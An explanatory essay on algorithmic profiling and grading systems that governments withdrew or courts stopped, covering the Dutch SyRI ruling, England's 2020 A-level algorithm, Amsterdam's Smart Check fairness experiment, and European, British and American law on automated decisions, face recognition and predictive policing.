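The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") to help choose whom to investigate for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. Cities and national agencies could ask the social affairs minister to run it, and in practice they used it only in what officials called problem districts. A separate body combined the agencies' records under coded names. A model then gave people points for signs of possible fraud, such as two benefit recipients who seemed to live together but had registered at different addresses. If someone scored above a cut-off, analysts checked the case and could issue a risk report. The report stayed on file for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

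A coalition of human-rights lawyers and privacy groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They argued that SyRI was a dragnet, stigmatised poor neighbourhoods, and broke the European rule against fully automated decisions.

The Hague District Court ended the system on a narrower ground in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and requires any interference with it to be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was such an aim. They did not require the state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, and they wrote that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8.

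The judges objected to SyRI's secrecy combined with the amount of data it could use. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might adjust their behaviour. Without this information, the judges could not tell whether SyRI linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, or even whether the state was describing the technology correctly. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and no independent body checked beforehand whether each project needed all of them. The judges found only a risk of discrimination, and they did not decide whether SyRI broke the rule against automated decisions.

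In Lazar's terms, the ruling concerned how the state used its power, and it left open a lawful way to profile welfare recipients. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, told parliament in a letter that the government would not appeal (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). She added that SyRI had not proved effective and that she wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

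The government lost little by giving up SyRI. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that five municipalities asked for an analysis in the system's first five years and that officials carried out only two. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems in response to the ruling.

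But similar profiling continued under another name. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that Dutch agencies had kept combining records to look for fraud in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. The risk indicators listed in the agencies' documents included having a baby as a single mother on welfare, and the agencies also analysed water and electricity use. A mother of three in Zaandam said that inspectors had gone through her family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

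In November 2023, ministers told parliament in *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023) that the agencies would start no new neighbourhood projects until they had finished a fresh privacy assessment. Projects already under way would continue, so Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* overstates the announcement by calling it a halt to all the projects.

A wider data-sharing law took effect on 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it sets strict conditions for four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering and related problems. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued over SyRI, published an article in which the coalition's spokesman called the bill SyRI's successor. The comparison fits the law's method better than its purpose, because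 the law also pools records from many bodies but isn't mainly about welfare fraud.

### A-level grades in 2020

In 2020, students in England got a grading algorithm withdrawn in four days. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel that summer's A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank their students in each subject. It feared that generous predictions would devalue the grades, so it used a statistical model to keep national results close to normal.

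For each subject, the model took a school's results from previous years and adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the resulting grades to students in the order their teacher had ranked them. Suppose a chemistry class had 20 students, and the model gave it two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail. The top two students in the teacher's ranking got As and the bottom student failed, even if the teacher thought five students deserved As and had predicted a C for the student at the bottom.

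Ofqual's process gave full weight to teachers' predictions only in very small classes, and partial weight in fairly small ones. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. Yet Ofqual had compared results across social groups and reported no evidence that its process had introduced bias.

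When the results came out on 13 August 2020, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and some prepared lawsuits. Their main objection was that Ofqual had judged them by other people's results. A gifted student at a school where no one had ever earned a top grade had almost no way to get one, and could not take an exam to prove the model wrong. Better calibration could not have resolved this objection, because the model could match the expected national results perfectly and still give thousands of people a grade that did not reflect their work.

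Ministers and Ofqual backed down on 17 August, before any court had ruled, and gave each student the teacher's prediction or the model's grade, whichever was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about a quarter in 2019. Some students had already lost their first-choice university place, and popular courses now had more qualified applicants than universities had planned for. Teachers' predictions have biases of their own, and without exams nobody could measure which method was more accurate.

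Redden and Grant, in *Learning from cancelled systems*, write that the episode exposed fears about algorithms that go well beyond education. The people affected were also unusually well placed to object. Hundreds of thousands of them received their results on the same morning, could compare them, and had parents who vote. A welfare applicant flagged by a model usually has none of these advantages.

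### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a fraud model intended to avoid the failures of SyRI and of a worse scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from design to end.

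When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this screening, so that investigators could look into fewer people and find more errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

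Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

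The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own privacy bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city dropped some variables in response to the council's criticism, but after several meetings the council asked it to end the whole experiment. In March 2022 the council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was "disproportionate". The city, which had given recipients influence over the design but no power to refuse it, went ahead anyway.

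The council's distrust seems to be common among people who receive benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions. Offering a right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

#### Choosing what to equalise

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

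| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The measures conflict here as they did in the COMPAS dispute. A flag was more likely to be correct for a non-Dutch applicant, yet a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating was much more likely to get one. The city decided to equalise the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged by that measure, and 1.7 times as likely by the measure in the fourth row, which covers only people who did not need investigating.

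On recent applications, the first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. In response, the data scientists changed the training to give less weight to non-Western applicants' past cases that had needed investigation and more to those that had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap almost vanished, but a gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the difference in how often a flag was wrong for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

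#### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was no better at finding the cases that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. For example, if a model catches 60% of problem applications and wrongly flags 25% of sound ones, it will flag 425 of 1,000 applications when half have problems, and 300 of those flags will be correct. When only 50 of the 1,000 have problems, it will flag about 268, and only 30 of those flags will be correct. The city could have raised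 the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final end to autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

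#### Were the caseworkers fairer?

Amsterdam went back to using the caseworkers the model was meant to replace. The city had tested them too, and like the model at the end of the pilot, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

It is harder to say whether the model or the caseworkers did worse. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a caseworker also reviewed each pilot application, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the usual screening, which left nothing to compare it with directly. The claim that the model was no better than caseworkers is probably based on the caseworkers' earlier record.

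Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that by returning to the old process, the city chose a biased one. Jiahao Chen, who advises on AI ethics, asks why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it never tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. One could answer Chen that a new system must justify its cost and intrusion, and a model that merely matches the old process doesn't. That is a good reason to drop the model, but it doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers' bias uncorrected.

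The fairness effort uncovered the first model's bias before it harmed anyone, revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured, and gave officials the evidence to stop. The city also shared its models with reporters, whereas Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested its own fraud model for bias against vulnerable groups. But the effort could not guarantee that a correction made on old cases would hold for new ones, and it did not address the Participation Council's objection to scoring welfare applicants at all. The digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, thinks it used every tool that responsible AI recommends on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

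In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness specialist Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. She finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore give up fraud algorithms, and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud.

### When European law forbids a decision by machine

The Hague judges left aside the European right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, which comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The right covers only serious decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand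 human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say that it had not calculated the score and SCHUFA that it had not refused the loan, leaving the woman unable to enforce Article 22 against either.

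The SCHUFA ruling answers part of Stone and Mittelstadt's worry about companies such as Northpointe, which gain power over decisions they do not formally make. But whether the rule applies depends on how people use the score. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Kentucky judges who went back to their old habits would probably fall outside the rule, and so would Amsterdam's three employees if they really reviewed each case. Article 22 also does not require the purpose of a decision to be acceptable. A court could jail people for predicted crimes without breaking it, as long as a judge genuinely made the decision.

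#### The AI Act's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses outright. The first bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover certain kinds of social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. These uses remain unlawful even if the software becomes more accurate or treats groups equally, which is in line with the critics' claim that some systems should not exist.

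Of the bans in the EU AI Act, the one on crime prediction is closest to the dispute over risk scores. It prohibits using AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of these characteristics, and says that the authorities should judge people by what they have done.

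Each part of this wording narrows the ban. Software may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban concerns predictions about people, so police can generally use software that predicts where burglaries will happen, even if it directs patrols to the same poor neighbourhoods every night. A tool that also considers facts beyond the profile may fall outside the ban because its predictions are not based "solely" on profiling. The Act lists tools that predict reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling among its permitted high-risk systems. A vendor could argue that a COMPAS-like score belongs in this category because a judge combines it with the facts of the case.

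The EU AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, but lets governments allow it for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing a terrorist attack, or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. The Act does not ban face recognition searches of recorded footage, but classes them as high-risk.

#### Permission with conditions

High-risk systems are legal if their makers and users meet certain duties. These systems include many tools for hiring, credit, education, policing and public benefits. Makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before using one. Amsterdam did most of this voluntarily. Its experience suggests that these duties can expose a bad system, but an agency could also complete every assessment and still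 use the system over the objections of the people affected.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect that July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems used for purposes such as hiring, welfare and policing now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The crime-prediction ban still applies, so European law currently forbids a small set of uses, but most of its conditions on the much larger set of permitted uses have yet to take effect.

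The Act's scope also depends on what counts as AI. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That could exempt a points system like the one the Dutch state described in the SyRI case, or an algorithm like the one that cut home care in Arkansas, however much harm it did.

### British and American rules

The United Kingdom kept Article 22, which forbids significant decisions by software alone, with exceptions, when it left the EU, but has since weakened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows such decisions, but organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The new approach is close to Huq's proposal of a right to a well-calibrated machine decision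 in place of a human one.

Britain has no general ban on predictive policing or face recognition. Ed Bridges, a campaigner whose face South Wales Police had scanned in public, won a case against the force in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges' reasons resembled those in the SyRI case. They found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force wrote stricter rules and later started using the technology again. In December 2025, the government began consulting on a new legal framework for police face recognition while also paying for more camera vans.

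The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 22 or the AI Act's prohibitions. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, monitor it, and offer people human review or an appeal where appropriate. It also told them to stop using a system if they could not meet the minimum standards. A later administration can withdraw these instructions, and they don't bind employers or local police.

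Outright bans have come mainly from cities. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned face recognition because of concerns about bias and inaccuracy, usually after years of campaigning. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try predictive policing, in 2020 became the first in the country to ban it. The council could still approve a system if research showed that it would protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias.

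Several bans did not last or did not hold:

- **New Orleans** banned both technologies in December 2020. In 2022, as violent crime rose, the council let police use face recognition to investigate serious offences. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live face-recognition alerts for about two years, which the city's rules did not allow.
- **Virginia** barred local police from using face recognition in 2021 unless the legislature approved it. The legislature approved it a year later, on conditions that included 98% accuracy in federal tests.
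- **Baltimore** gave its 2021 ban on private use an expiry date and let it lapse at the end of 2022.
- **San Francisco** kept its ban, but its police asked other agencies at least five times to run searches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation in 2024.

Virginia's reversal supports the sociologist Kevin Haggerty's doubts about complaining that a surveillance technology doesn't work, because the state then allowed police to use the technology if it scored well on a test. Campaigners who objected to police surveillance itself had gained only a year's delay.

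The Los Angeles police ended two predictive policing programmes without a council ban. They dropped LASER, which scored individuals, around the time of a critical review by the department's inspector general. They stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, in 2020, and the chief cited budget pressure from the pandemic. The company behind PredPol later closed, but SoundThinking, which sells software for directing patrols, hired its engineers and bought some of its technology.

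### What changed for the people affected

Claimants in the SyRI and South Wales cases won without having to prove discrimination. The judges faulted the authorities for being unable to rule it out. This standard is much easier for claimants to meet, because the authority usually holds the data they would need for proof. It also gives the authority an obvious remedy, which is to publish more, run the missing tests and start again. Protest worked faster than litigation for the English students. Cost mostly contributed to the withdrawal of systems that already had critics.

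None of the three European systems has returned, but Dutch agencies continued to profile poor neighbourhoods, and Amsterdam still investigates welfare applicants. *Automating Distrust* reports the case of Fatima, a young woman with multiple sclerosis whom investigators found through a later profiling project. The city accused her of secretly living with her parents and blocked her benefits, although she was entitled to them wherever she lived.

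People fared best when a government reversed its past decisions as well as stopping the system. The English students received new grades within days. Australia agreed in 2020 to refund about A$720 million in robodebts, though the refunds could not undo years of stress and, for some, bankruptcy. The SyRI ruling brought no comparable relief to people whom inspectors had already visited. In Amsterdam, applicants avoided a model that would have led to more investigations, but they still faced a process that was biased in much the same way. No study has followed the people in all 61 cases, so these examples can't show how often stopping a system helps.

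Redden and colleagues recommend that any agency proposing a new system first explain publicly how it has dealt with the failures of similar ones. Under that rule, the Dutch ministries would have had to defend their neighbourhood projects against the SyRI judgment before running them. De Zwart asks why Amsterdam doesn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. According to the ministers' 2023 letter, the Dutch agencies that search neighbourhoods for fraud now also aim to find unclaimed income support. They would be combining the same kinds of records about the same people, so the privacy objection would remain, but people who were flagged could be offered money rather than have their homes searched.
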